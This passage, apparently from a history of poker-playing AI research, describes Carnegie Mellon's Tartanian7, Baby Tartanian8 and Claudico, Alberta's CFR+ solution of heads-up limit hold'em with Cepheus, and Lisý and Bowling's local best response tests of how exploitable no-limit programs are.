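2. It sent these sequences to all 60 blades. Each blade dealt flops from its own group and ran the rest of the iteration using its own memory.
3. The blades sent back the average winnings they had calculated, and the head core combined them to update the regrets before the flop.

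The groups contained different numbers of flops, so the head core used a weighted average:

u = Σ Fₖ · uₖ / Σ Fₖ

Here uₖ is the result from blade k and Fₖ is the number of flops it could have dealt. Without the weights, flops in small groups would have counted too much.

Communication between blades took about 60 microseconds of a 15-millisecond iteration, or 0.4% of the time. The blades lost more time waiting for one another, because hands on some blades tended to end early with a fold, and the head core could not continue until the slowest blade had finished.

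### Tartanian7 against a large server

Tartanian7's computation ran for 1,200 hours, or 50 days. Its abstract game was six times larger than that of any earlier no-limit program. For comparison, the researchers also ran the best previous method on a 64-core server, with the same bet sizes and the largest card abstraction that fit comfortably.

| | Server | Tartanian7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 64 | 961 |
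| Memory | 512 GB | 128 GB per blade |
| Buckets in each round from the flop | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Game states | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 5.49 × 10¹⁵ |
| Information sets | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 6.6 × 10¹⁰ |

They saved both strategies at several points during the computation and played them against the two strongest no-limit programs of 2013, Alberta's Hyperborean and Eric Jackson's Slumbot. The supercomputer's strategy did better against both opponents at every point tested.

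The early lead is notable because a larger game normally takes longer to produce a good strategy. Brown and Sandholm explained in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* that designers therefore usually chose the size of an abstraction to suit the computing time they expected to have. Tartanian7's extra cores probably made up for the larger game's slower start. However, the experiment changed the number of cores, the size of the game and the method of grouping hands at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It also measured winnings against two opponents rather than exploitability.

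### Choosing between folding, calling and betting

Carnegie Mellon had used purification since 2010, but the method works badly when an abstraction contains many bet sizes. If the computed strategy folds 10% of the time, calls 25%, and splits the other 65% among four bet sizes, with none above 20%, purification picks the call even though the strategy usually bets.

For Tartanian7, the researchers added the probabilities of all bet sizes to get a single probability of betting. If the probability of folding was above 20%, the program always folded. Otherwise it chose the more likely of calling and betting, and if it bet, it used the most likely bet size. The researchers favoured folding because it reduces the effect of luck, which helps the stronger player. They also suggested that a program without a clear choice now will probably lack one later in the hand, when more chips are at stake.

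They tested the finished strategy against the same two programs from 2013. Results are in mb/h.

| Adjustment | Against Hyperborean | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | +30 ± 32 | +10 ± 27 |
| Removing actions below 15% | +35 ± 30 | +19 ± 25 |
| Purification | +55 ± 27 | +19 ± 22 |
| New method | +39 ± 26 | +103 ± 21 |

Without any adjustment, Tartanian7 did not clearly beat Slumbot or Hyperborean, even with a much larger abstract game. The new method gained 93 mb/h against Slumbot but only 9 against Hyperborean, which is well within the margin of error. The researchers had compared different folding thresholds against these same two opponents, so the results may overstate how much the method helps against others. They acknowledged that any of these adjustments could make a program more exploitable.

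### The 2014 results

Tartanian7 beat all 13 opponents by statistically significant margins, as Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Tartanian7*, reported. Its average of 479 mb/h came mostly from weak programs. The three weakest lost 980, 1,474 and 1,819 mb/h, more than the 750 they would have lost by folding every hand, and they account for over two-thirds of the total. The strongest opponents kept the score much closer:

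| Opponent | Tartanian7's win (mb/h) |
|---|---|
| Prelude | 20 ± 16 |
| Hyperborean | 21 ± 16 |
| Slumbot | 33 ± 16 |
| Nyx | 121 ± 38 |
| HibiscusBiscuit | 125 ± 44 |

Against programs of this standard, a decisive result took tens of thousands of hands, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *High Stakes*.

Other teams had often entered a different program under each scoring rule. Tuomas Sandholm, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, said in Card Player's interview *Championship Poker Bot* that Tartanian7 won both events with one fixed strategy and did not try to exploit its opponents.

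That year the chair set the wrong blind sizes for heads-up limit, and the organisers had to change the results they had first announced. The Annual Computer Poker Competition's results page lists Escabeche as the corrected winner, with no significant difference between Hyperborean and Feste behind it. The page does not give the original order, so readers cannot tell from it which programs moved. The error did not affect Tartanian7's wins, which were in a different game.

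### Skipping actions with very poor regret

For its next entrant, Carnegie Mellon reduced the work in each iteration. Regret matching gives an action zero probability when its total regret is negative, but ordinary CFR still works through everything that could follow it, in case the action starts to look better. An older shortcut skipped parts of the game the opponent's current strategy would never reach. In *Regret-Based Pruning in Extensive-Form Games*, Brown and Sandholm extended this to parts the player's own strategy would never reach.

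Suppose Alice's total regret for a very large bet is −1,000, and one iteration can raise it by at most 1. The total cannot become positive in the next 1,000 iterations, so Alice will not make the bet during that time. Her plans for what to do after the bet cannot affect Bob's regrets or her own decisions elsewhere in the game. The algorithm can therefore ignore that part of the game and return to it later.

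When it returns, it works out Alice's best response to Bob's average strategy over the skipped iterations. It then updates her regrets as if she had played that response in every one of them. One pass through that part of the game replaces 1,000. In general, the number of iterations that the algorithm can safely skip is at least

m = |R(I, a)| / (U(I, a) − L(I)), rounded down

where R(I, a) is the negative regret, U(I, a) is the most the player could win after taking action a, and L(I) is the worst possible result from information set I. The algorithm can often wait longer, because regrets change more slowly when the opponent is unlikely to let the hand reach that point.

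The saving can be large because the effects of the two shortcuts multiply. If each player avoids actions leading to 90% of the game, the older method still visits 10% of it on each iteration, while regret-based pruning visits 10% of 10%, or 1%. In Brown and Sandholm's experiments, regret-based pruning was more than ten times faster than the older method, and its advantage grew with the size of the game. It also kept CFR's guarantee of approaching an equilibrium.

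Carnegie Mellon's 2016 program used a sampled version, for which nobody had proved that guarantee. *Baby Tartanian8* (Brown and Sandholm, 2016) reports a preliminary experiment comparing it with external sampling on the same abstraction and 64 cores. The new version did substantially better against Tartanian7. But it seemed to do harm as the strategy approached equilibrium, so the researchers turned it off for the last five days of the main computation.

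Later that year they found a way to save memory as well. *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (Brown and Sandholm, 2016) describes a form of the algorithm that can delete the old regrets for a skipped part of the game, because it rebuilds the missing regrets from the opponent's average strategy over the whole run. The published version, Brown and Sandholm's *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Pruning*, reports a sevenfold saving in memory, with larger savings in larger games.

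### Baby Tartanian8

The 2016 computation ran on Comet, at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, and used 3,408 cores for about 600 hours. This came to roughly two million core-hours, about three-quarters more than for Tartanian7. Brown and Sandholm again divided the game by the flop, but they allowed the opponent more bet sizes than they allowed their own program. The program could then respond sensibly to unusual bets without having those bets among its own options.

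This meant solving two abstract games, one for each seat, and keeping half of each solution. Claudico, which Carnegie Mellon built for a 2015 match against professionals, had also used a separate abstraction for each seat, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *LIFE is NOT Chess*.

It is unclear whether Baby Tartanian8 used a larger abstraction than Tartanian7. Each of its two games had 1.6 × 10¹⁴ states, about 34 times fewer than Tartanian7's, but its final strategy took up 16 terabytes. At the usual eight bytes per number, that is about 2 × 10¹² probabilities, roughly 11 times as many as Tartanian7's 1.8 × 10¹¹. The researchers may have counted states differently in the two years.

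The contest accepted programs of up to 200 gigabytes, so the strategy had to shrink by a factor of 80. Brown and Sandholm purified it, storing only one action for each situation. With four possible actions, two bits record the choice, compared with 256 bits for four probabilities. They left the strategy before the flop unpurified because it took up only 170 kilobytes and random choices there would make the program harder to exploit.

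"Baby" in Baby Tartanian8 refers to this reduction. The organisers' machines imposed another limit. Waugh had warned entrants that these machines were "quite a bit less powerful than many desktop machines". In *Carnegie Mellon "Baby Tartanian8" Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition*, Spice and Froelich quote Sandholm as saying that the processing limit also ruled out sophisticated computation during play.

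Brown and Sandholm did not report a match between the full strategy and the reduced one, so it is unknown how much the reduction weakened the program. The effect may have been small in the contest, since purification had improved the match results of both Tartanian4 and Tartanian7. But Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, expected the purified program to be highly exploitable by a worst-case opponent, though they did not test it.

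### Repeated cards and a narrow win in 2016

Baby Tartanian8 won on total bankroll, but the organisers first placed it third in the runoff, based on extra matches that repeated the same cards. Waugh explained that the cards repeated because he had generated 64-bit seeds for a dealing program that expected 32-bit ones. Baby Tartanian8 made few random choices after the flop, which probably made the matches even more alike. Waugh described the result as "an effective sample size of two" between the top programs.

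A member of the poker community noticed the error. The organisers then ran new matches among the top four, then more between the top two, and added an error message to the dealing program. In the corrected results, Baby Tartanian8 came first, Slumbot second and Act1, by the independent programmer Tim Reiff, third.

The corrected margins were still small. Lisý and Bowling report that Slumbot lost to the winner by 11.9 ± 10.3 mb/h. Act1 lost to the two programs above it by an average of 16.8 ± 14.4 mb/h. A lead of 12 mb/h is 12 big blinds over 1,000 hands, and both players start every hand with 200 big blinds.

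Carnegie Mellon's lead over its closest rival in 2016 was no larger than in 2014, when Tartanian7 beat Prelude by 20 mb/h, although the computation had grown by about three-quarters. The rivals had improved too. According to Brown and Sandholm, the top three programs of 2016 all divided the game by the flop, as Tartanian7 had done. Without the extra computation, Carnegie Mellon might have fallen behind.

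## 2015: Cepheus and the solution of heads-up limit hold'em

In January 2015 the Alberta group announced that it had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em. Its program, Cepheus, was exploitable for 0.986 mb/h. Slumbot, which won both limit events in 2012, was exploitable for 91 mb/h, according to Johanson's later thesis. Alberta computed Cepheus's strategy on the full game instead of an abstraction of it, using 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days.

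### What "essentially weakly solved" means

In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues took their terms for how fully a game is solved from a 1994 thesis by Allis. Solving a game ultra-weakly means finding its value under perfect play. Solving it weakly means also finding strategies that secure this value from the opening position, and solving it strongly means doing so from every position. The strong sense does not apply to poker, because a position partway through a hand has no unique value.

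A weak solution can still contain mistakes. Johanson notes that an equilibrium strategy may even fold the strongest possible hand, as long as it does so only after the opponent has taken an unprofitable action. The opponent cannot gain by provoking the mistake, so the mistake does not affect the strategy's exploitability.

The word "essentially" refers to the error that remains. CFR and its relatives approach an equilibrium without quite reaching it, so the researchers had to decide how close was close enough. They imagined an opponent who knows the whole strategy and plays a best response without error for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That is 61.3 million hands. The standard deviation of a single hand is about 5 big blinds, and one time in 20 a normally distributed result falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its expected value. This gives a threshold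 of

1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

or about 1 mb/h. If a strategy's exploitability is below that, even this opponent has at least a 1-in-20 chance of finishing a lifetime of play behind.

The threshold is partly a matter of choice. A stricter confidence level would change it, and duplicate matches between programs would reveal the same weakness in fewer hands. But 1 mb/h is only a fiftieth of the 50 mb/h that a professional hopes to win.

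### Three attempts that failed

Alberta first hoped to reach the threshold by solving a large enough abstraction with CFR. The 2011 measurements made this look unlikely, because long training overfitted the strategy to the abstract game.

The group then tried CFR-BR, which avoids this overfitting. With the abstraction from the group's 2011 contest entry, CFR-BR reached an exploitability of 37 mb/h. In 2012 the group built a much larger abstraction. In the first three rounds it merged only hands that were identical except for interchangeable suits, and on the river it had about two million buckets. Solving it took roughly two terabytes of memory and 1,024 cores, and exploitability fell only to 26.6 mb/h. From the trend, Johanson concluded that the method would reach 1 mb/h only when the abstract game was as large as the real one.

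A third algorithm, Neil Burch's CFR-D, avoided abstraction by splitting the game into parts. It needed far less memory, but the extra computing time made it impractical.

### How CFR+ differs from CFR

The algorithm that worked came from Oskari Tammelin, an independent programmer in Finland. Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, changed how the algorithm adds up regrets. In CFR, the total for a poor action can fall further and further below zero. CFR+ resets any negative total to zero after each update:

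R⁺ᵀ(I, a) = max( R⁺ᵀ⁻¹(I, a) + vᵀ(I, a) − vᵀ(I), 0 )

The values v are the same counterfactual values as in CFR, and the next strategy again chooses actions in proportion to their totals.

Suppose that raising has a regret of −1 on each of 1,000 iterations, and then Bob's strategy changes and the regret becomes +1. Under CFR, Alice's total regret for raising is then −1,000, so she needs 1,001 more iterations before she raises again. Under CFR+, the total is zero, so she raises again after one.

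CFR+ also updates the players in turn. It computes Alice's new strategy first, then updates Bob's regrets against that strategy. The original CFR updated both players at the same time.

When CFR+ averages its strategies, later ones count for more. Iteration t gets a weight of t:

σ̄ᵀ = 2 / (T² + T) · Σ t · σᵗ, summed over t = 1 to T

After three iterations the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the poor strategies from early in training soon have little effect. The same weighting made ordinary CFR perform worse.

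CFR+ goes through the whole game on every iteration, while most contest teams sampled a small part of it. In Alberta's tests, CFR+ with sampling did worse than CFR with sampling.

*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) compared CFR and CFR+ on ten random games in which each player chose among 1,000 actions. CFR took 510 iterations to reduce average exploitability to 0.001, and CFR+ took 83. CFR+ reached 0.0001 after 331 iterations, while CFR had still not reached it after 10,000.

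Nobody had proved that CFR+ must be faster than CFR. Tammelin and colleagues proved a bound on its error that shrinks at the same rate as CFR's, in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations. *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games* (2018) pointed out a gap in their proof, which relied on a theorem linking regret to equilibrium that does not directly apply when players update in turn. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) repaired the proof and recovered the original bound.

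The gap did not affect the result for Cepheus, because Alberta measured the finished strategy's exploitability with its 2011 best-response method. In any case, the proof covers only the average strategy, and Cepheus plays the current strategy from the end of the run. The group had computed both and discarded the average because it was more exploitable.

### Fitting the full game onto 200 machines

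The Alberta team merged only situations that differ by a swap of suits, which doesn't affect play. This left 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets, each with its own probabilities. Storing a regret and an average probability for each action would still have taken 262 terabytes, even with four-byte numbers.

Tammelin's compression made the data manageable. The program scaled each value and truncated it to an integer. It then sorted the public and private cards so that similar hands were next to each other, predicted each value from earlier ones, and stored only the prediction error. CFR+ suits this approach because many of its regrets are exactly zero.

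Tammelin and colleagues tried 11 scaling factors in Rhode Island hold'em, a small research game. With four of them, the rounding was too coarse for the strategy to reach 1 mb/h within 2,000 iterations. Large factors were reliable but used more space.

The compressed regrets were still too large for the machines' memory, so Alberta kept them on disk. It divided the game after the flop betting into 110,565 parts, one for each combination of 63 betting sequences and 1,755 different flops. One machine handled the play before this point and sent the other 199 the probabilities that the players would reach each part with each hand. Those machines loaded their parts from disk, updated them, saved them and returned the resulting values. Network traffic was about 2 gigabytes per iteration, and using disks added about 5% to the running time.

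| | |
|---|---|
| Machines | 200, each with 24 cores, 32 GB of memory and a 1 TB disk |
| Iterations | 1,579, averaging 61 minutes each |
| Running time | 68.5 days |
| Total computation | About 900 core-years |
| Disk space | 10.9 TB, not counting the discarded average strategy |
| Final exploitability | 0.986 mb/h |

This comes to about 7.9 million core-hours, nearly four times as many as Baby Tartanian8 used and roughly 6,000 times as many as Alberta's 2007 limit winner used. Some of this computation was unnecessary because it went into the discarded average. Faster algorithms have also appeared since. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) reports a variant that outperformed CFR+ in every game tested.

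The solution also showed that the dealer, who posts the small blind in heads-up play, wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mb/h when both sides play perfectly. Cepheus's strategy for the dealer guarantees at least 87.7 mb/h, and its strategy for the other seat limits any dealer to at most 89.7 mb/h.

Some of Cepheus's play matches expert opinion. For example, it almost never just calls on its first turn as dealer (0.06% of the time). But when it isn't the dealer, it plays more hands than most people do. Another equilibrium strategy might differ, so these may not be the only correct choices.

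### Cepheus against earlier programs

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the original paper, reports matches between Cepheus and Alberta's older programs. Most matches had a million duplicated hands. PsOpti4 was so slow that it played only 20,000, and the researchers could not measure its exploitability.

| Program | Exploitability (mb/h) | Loss to Cepheus (mb/h) |
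|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 (2003) | Not measured | 74.9 ± 23.7 |
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR strategy, 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | – |

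Cepheus was far less exploitable than any other program in the table. Even the strategy from Alberta's largest CFR-BR experiment, which is not in the table, was exploitable for 26.6 mb/h, 27 times as much as Cepheus. Yet the matches were much closer than the exploitability figures suggest. Hyperborean 2007 could lose 298 mb/h to a best response but lost only 27 mb/h to Cepheus.

Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than any of the earlier programs, so match results alone would have suggested steady progress, but it was the most exploitable of all those measured. Its designers had solved an abstraction in separate fragments, which allowed much finer detail but gave no guarantee about the worst case.

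An ordinary match of 100,000 hands has a margin of error of 31 mb/h, which is larger than Cepheus's lead over every program in the table except PsOpti4. Such a match could therefore easily have failed to show that Cepheus was stronger than a program exploitable for hundreds of milliblinds per hand.

Cepheus also played visitors to a public website, winning 170 mb/h over 3.56 million hands. Many visitors were probably weak players, and most did not finish even one 100-hand match. The researchers therefore took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands and split each one's hands into two sets, one for ranking the players and one for measuring their results, so that luck in the ranking would not affect the measurement. The top fifth still lost 87 mb/h, more than any of Alberta's older programs did. The researchers did not know whether any of them were professionals.

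### Why the same route was closed for no-limit

In 2013 Johanson thought that better hardware might eventually make an exact solution of limit hold'em possible. For no-limit, the prospects looked "bleak".

| | Heads-up limit | Heads-up no-limit, as played from 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Game states | 3.16 × 10¹⁷ | 6.31 × 10¹⁶⁴ |
| Memory for standard CFR | 523 terabytes | 1.09 × 10¹³⁸ yottabytes |

For limit, using smaller numbers, compressing the data and leaving out the average strategy reduced storage by a factor of about 48. The same saving in no-limit would still leave more than 10¹³⁶ yottabytes (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes). Faster processors could not make up that difference, so no-limit teams still needed abstraction. CFR+ was also hard to use on their large abstract games, because the teams relied on sampling to process these games in a reasonable time.

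### What the contest contributed

Bowling and colleagues credited the contest with making limit hold'em the focus of dozens of research groups and hobbyists after 2006 and with driving progress in solving larger games. Before Cepheus, the largest simplified version of limit hold'em solved with CFR had 3.8 × 10¹⁰ information sets. Eric Jackson, Slumbot's creator, reported that solution in 2012.

The University of Alberta had begun working on the game before the contest existed, but it developed CFR while competing. The final advance came from Tammelin, who was outside the university and invented both CFR+ and the compression method. Burch and Johanson wrote the version for large clusters, Johanson tuned it and ran the computation, and Michael Bowling led the project. Compute Canada and Calcul Québec provided the machines.

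The contest rewarded programs for beating other entrants, and by 2014 the limit entrants were so closely matched that the organisers dropped the runoff event. Alberta needed a different measure of progress towards its goal of 1 mb/h. CFR-BR had brought the group much closer to that goal but had not helped it win matches.

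## 2015 and 2016: leading programs against professionals and a simple exploiter

Researchers could not calculate the exploitability of a full-size no-limit program, so until 2015 they judged these programs mainly by playing them against one another. That year Claudico, Carnegie Mellon's successor to Tartanian7, lost to four professionals by 91.6 mb/h. In 2016 Lisý and Bowling tested four strong contest programs against a simple exploiting player, which beat each of them by more than 3,000 mb/h.

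### Four professionals in Pittsburgh

Claudico played Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh from 24 April to 8 May 2015. All four ranked among the world's top ten heads-up no-limit players, according to *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015). Each played 20,000 hands. As in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, the blinds were 50 and 100 chips, and stacks were reset to 20,000 chips for every hand.

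The organisers used duplicate deals. They paired Polk with Les and Kim with Li, and each professional received the cards that Claudico held against the other member of the pair. The partners played in separate rooms so they could not compare hands.

Sam Ganzfried, who built Claudico with Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, gives the prize rule in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015). Each player received $10,000, and profits decided how the other $60,000 of the purse was split. A player with a profit of x chips received, in dollars,

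10,000 + 60,000 · (x − L) / Σ (x − L)

where L is the lowest of the four profits and the sum covers all four players. The prizes below follow from this formula.

| Player | Partner | Result (chips) | Result (mb/h) | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Kim | +529,033 | +265 | $44,676 |
| Polk | Les | +213,671 | +107 | $26,735 |
| Kim | Li | +70,491 | +35 | $18,589 |
| Les | Polk | −80,482 | −40 | $10,000 |
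| All four | | +732,713 | +91.6 | $100,000 |

Duplicate play removes luck only from the combined result of a pair. Li and Kim together won 150 mb/h, and Polk and Les together won 33 mb/h. The individual results are much less reliable, so Les's loss does not show that he played worse than Claudico.

### A loss or a tie

Carnegie Mellon announced a "statistical tie". Sandholm pointed out that the professionals' lead was less than half of 1% of the 170 million chips bet (Crowe, 2015, *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*). But the number of chips bet is a poor guide to the effect of luck. At the same rate of betting, a professional who won 50 mb/h, the usual target for a strong player, would gain only about a quarter of 1% of the chips bet.

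A significance test gives better support for Sandholm's position. Ganzfried reports that the result was significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level. If this was an ordinary two-sided test, the 95% margin of error was between 92 and 109 mb/h. The result was therefore just compatible with an even match, but equally compatible with Claudico being 180 mb/h weaker than its opponents.

The organisers had hoped for a clearer answer. Walters and Watts (2015) wrote in *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point of "Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence"* that the design would ensure a scientifically significant outcome. At about that time the professionals led by 626,892 chips after 42,100 hands, and Crowe (2015), in *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI*, described a lead of around 600,000 as significant. The effect of luck on a total grows with the square root of the number of hands, so a lead equivalent to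 600,000 would be about 830,000 after 80,000 hands. The professionals finished about 100,000 short of that, having won 149 mb/h over the first 42,100 hands but only 28 mb/h over the rest.

Polk disputed that the match was a tie. He told the Los Angeles Times that Carnegie Mellon would have seen the result differently if Claudico had been ahead. The professionals had won on nine of the 13 full days, which Polk called "a pretty good win ratio". This is weak evidence against a tie, because in an even match the professionals would win on at least nine of 13 days about 13% of the time.

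In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) cited the match as an example of how hard it is to evaluate no-limit players. They wrote that professionals consider Claudico's losing margin huge, yet after 80,000 hands it was on the edge of statistical significance. Their method, AIVAT, corrects each result for the luck of the deal and for the random choices of any player whose strategy is known. For each random event, it adds the average estimated value of all the possible outcomes and subtracts the estimated value of the one that occurred. These corrections average zero, so they do not favour either player. In no-limit hold'em, the method can reduce the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten.

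The professionals were probably stronger, but how much stronger is very uncertain. Top players have also beaten each other by larger margins. Ganzfried mentions a 15,000-hand match in which Kim beat another professional, Nick Frame, by 139 mb/h, and one in which Polk beat Ben Sulsky by 247 mb/h.

### How Claudico played

According to Brown and Sandholm's *Claudico* (2015), the program's strategy took more than a million core-hours to compute and filled about two terabytes. The team kept improving the strategy on the Blacklight supercomputer during the match.

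Claudico's main advance over Tartanian7 was endgame solving. When a hand reached the river, Claudico replaced its stored strategy with a newly computed one. It first worked out how likely each player was to hold each possible hand, assuming both had followed the stored strategy so far. It then sorted the hands into new buckets based on those probabilities and solved the round by linear programming. GS2 had done something similar in limit hold'em in 2006. The method does not guarantee low exploitability, but Polk told Ganzfried that the river was the strongest part of Claudico's game.

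Claudico also made bets that people rarely make, from a tenth of the pot to many times its size, whereas most professionals bet between half the pot and the whole pot. In close to 10% of hands it "limped", meaning it only called on its first turn instead of raising. The program's name is Latin for "I limp". Poker books treat limping as a beginner's mistake.

### The wrong pot and the wrong bluff

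Ganzfried singled out two weaknesses. The more serious one arose when an opponent bet an amount that was missing from Claudico's abstraction. Claudico then chose at random between the nearest smaller size, A, and the nearest larger size, B. With all bets measured as fractions of the pot, it treated a bet of x as A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / [ (B − A)(1 + x) ]

*Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) gives an example of how this can go wrong. The pot holds 5,000 chips, each player has 17,500 left, and the abstraction contains bets of 5,000 and 17,500. The opponent bets 10,000. Here A = 1, B = 3.5 and x = 2, so Claudico's rule would treat the bet as 5,000 with 40% probability. If the program then calls, it continues with a strategy computed for a pot of 15,000 with 12,500 chips behind, although the pot really holds 25,000 and each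 player has 7,500 left.

In one hand of the match, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit against a pair of nines. It folded before the flop after putting in almost 10,000 chips, half its stack. Its translation rule had treated the opponent's raise as smaller than it was, so it was using a strategy for a hand in which it had put in only about 7,000. Calling would have taken about 10,000 more chips for a pot of 40,000, so Claudico needed to win only 25% of the time. Its hand would have won about 33% of the time against the nines.

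A similar mistake made Claudico fold a strong hand on the turn after putting about three-quarters of its stack in the pot. The rule had only a 3% chance of choosing the interpretation that led to the fold. Each such error was unlikely, but Ganzfried warned that they could become costly against people who knew about them and tried to cause them.

Adding bet sizes would narrow the gaps in the abstraction but not close them, because the game still had to fit into the available memory and computing time. Endgame solving corrected the pot size on the river, but Claudico could already have made a mistake by then.

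Claudico's other weakness was its choice of hands for very large bluffs. In one hand it bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of about 1,700 with three spades on the table and no spade of its own. Bets this large can be correct, and a player who makes them must sometimes bluff, or opponents will fold everything except their best hands. But some weak hands are better for bluffing than others. Suppose the public cards are the jack, ten and four of spades, the king of clubs and the queen of hearts. The three of spades with the two of clubs is as weak as the three and two of clubs, but a player who holds the three of spades knows the opponent cannot have a flush containing it, so the opponent is less likely to be able to call.

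Claudico's river solver sorted hands by their chance of winning, so it put both of these hands in the same bucket. The team removed the largest bets partway through the match. Kim later told Ganzfried that, according to the professionals' analysis, Claudico had been making money from those bets.

### An exploiter that looks one action ahead

The professionals had to guess Claudico's strategy from its play. Lisý and Bowling gave their exploiter, local best response, direct access to the strategy of the program it tested. The exploiter does not learn, and it does not plan a whole hand in advance. Below, Alice is the exploiter and Bob is the program.

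At the start of a hand, Alice treats every pair of cards that Bob could hold as equally likely. Each time Bob acts, she looks up how often he would have taken that action with each pair h. She multiplies the probability of the pair by that figure:

π(h) ← π(h) · σ(s, h, a)

Here s is the public state (the bets and the public cards), a is Bob's action, and σ is his strategy. She then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. This keeps an exact record of what Bob may hold, without using buckets.

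To choose her own action, Alice assumes that nobody will bet again after it, and that Bob can fold only immediately. Folding counts as zero. If the pot is P, calling costs c and her chance of winning is w, calling is worth

U(call) = wP − (1 − w)c

If she raises by a, Bob folds with probability f. Otherwise her chance of winning changes to w′, because the hands that Bob keeps are usually stronger. The raise is worth

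U(a) = fP + (1 − f) · [ w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(c + a) ]

She takes the action with the highest value and folds if none is above zero.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob are on the river with 100 in the pot. Before Bob acts, he is equally likely to hold a weak hand, which Alice beats, or a strong one, which beats her. He checks 90% of his weak hands and 30% of his strong ones, so after he checks, the chance that he is weak is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. He would fold 40% of his weak hands to a bet of 100 and 90% of them to a bet of 1,000, but would never fold a strong hand.

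| Alice's action | Chance that Bob folds | Alice's chance of winning if he does not | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | – | 75% | 75 |
| Bet 100 | 30% | 64% | 95 |
| Bet 1,000 | 67.5% | 23% | −100 |

Alice bets 100. Her assumptions may be wrong, since Bob might raise, but they affect only her choice of action. The test records the chips she actually wins. She is playing a legal strategy, and a best response by definition wins at least as much as any legal strategy, so

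average winnings of local best response ≤ exploitability

The average must cover both seats and enough hands to limit the effect of luck. The test does not set an upper limit on Bob's exploitability, because a better player than Alice may still win a lot from him even if she wins nothing.

Lisý and Bowling first tried local best response on a program that always calls. The best strategy against it is to wait for the river and bet everything with any hand that is more likely to win than lose. That means betting 200 big blinds half the time and winning three-quarters of those bets, for an average gain of ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34, because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead and sometimes fell behind later. When the researchers made it check or call for the first two rounds, it won 49.

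### Results against the contest programs

Lisý and Bowling tested Alberta's Hyperborean programs from 2013 and 2014, along with Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in the 2016 runoff. They asked the teams behind all three leading programs of 2016 to take part, but Carnegie Mellon could not support a test of Baby Tartanian8 before the paper's deadline. They did not test Tartanian7 or Claudico either.

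They also tested a program that distinguished every hand but recognized only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything. It played with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200.

The table gives the exploiter's winnings in mb/h. In the rows for the last two rounds, the exploiter always checked or called before the turn. The 56 bets are all-in and 55 other sizes, from 5% of the pot to about 95 times the pot. The exploiter could always fold or call as well.

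| Exploiter's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | No card abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 | −424 ± 37 |
| Fold or call, last two rounds | 1,006 ± 76 | 608 ± 61 | 496 ± 55 | 390 ± 55 | −819 ± 52 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 | −536 ± 87 |
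| The program's own bet sizes, last two rounds | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | Not tested | Not tested | −536 ± 87 |
| 56 bets, all rounds | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 | 1,607 ± 76 |
| 56 bets, last two rounds | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 | 2,403 ± 87 |

Each of the four contest programs lost more than 3,180 mb/h in at least one version of the test, even after allowing for the margin of error. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mb/h, less than a quarter as much. The programs' losses are far larger than the exploitability of 135 to 422 mb/h that Johanson and colleagues had measured in limit programs. One reason is probably that a limit player can lose at most 24 big blinds in a hand, whereas these programs could lose 200.

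The exploiter won between 390 and 1,048 mb/h against the contest programs without betting, by deciding well when to call and when to fold. Most of the rest of its winnings came from allowing it two common bets, pot-sized and all-in, in the last two rounds. Betting earlier usually reduced its winnings, because it placed large bets before it had much information about the opponent's hand.

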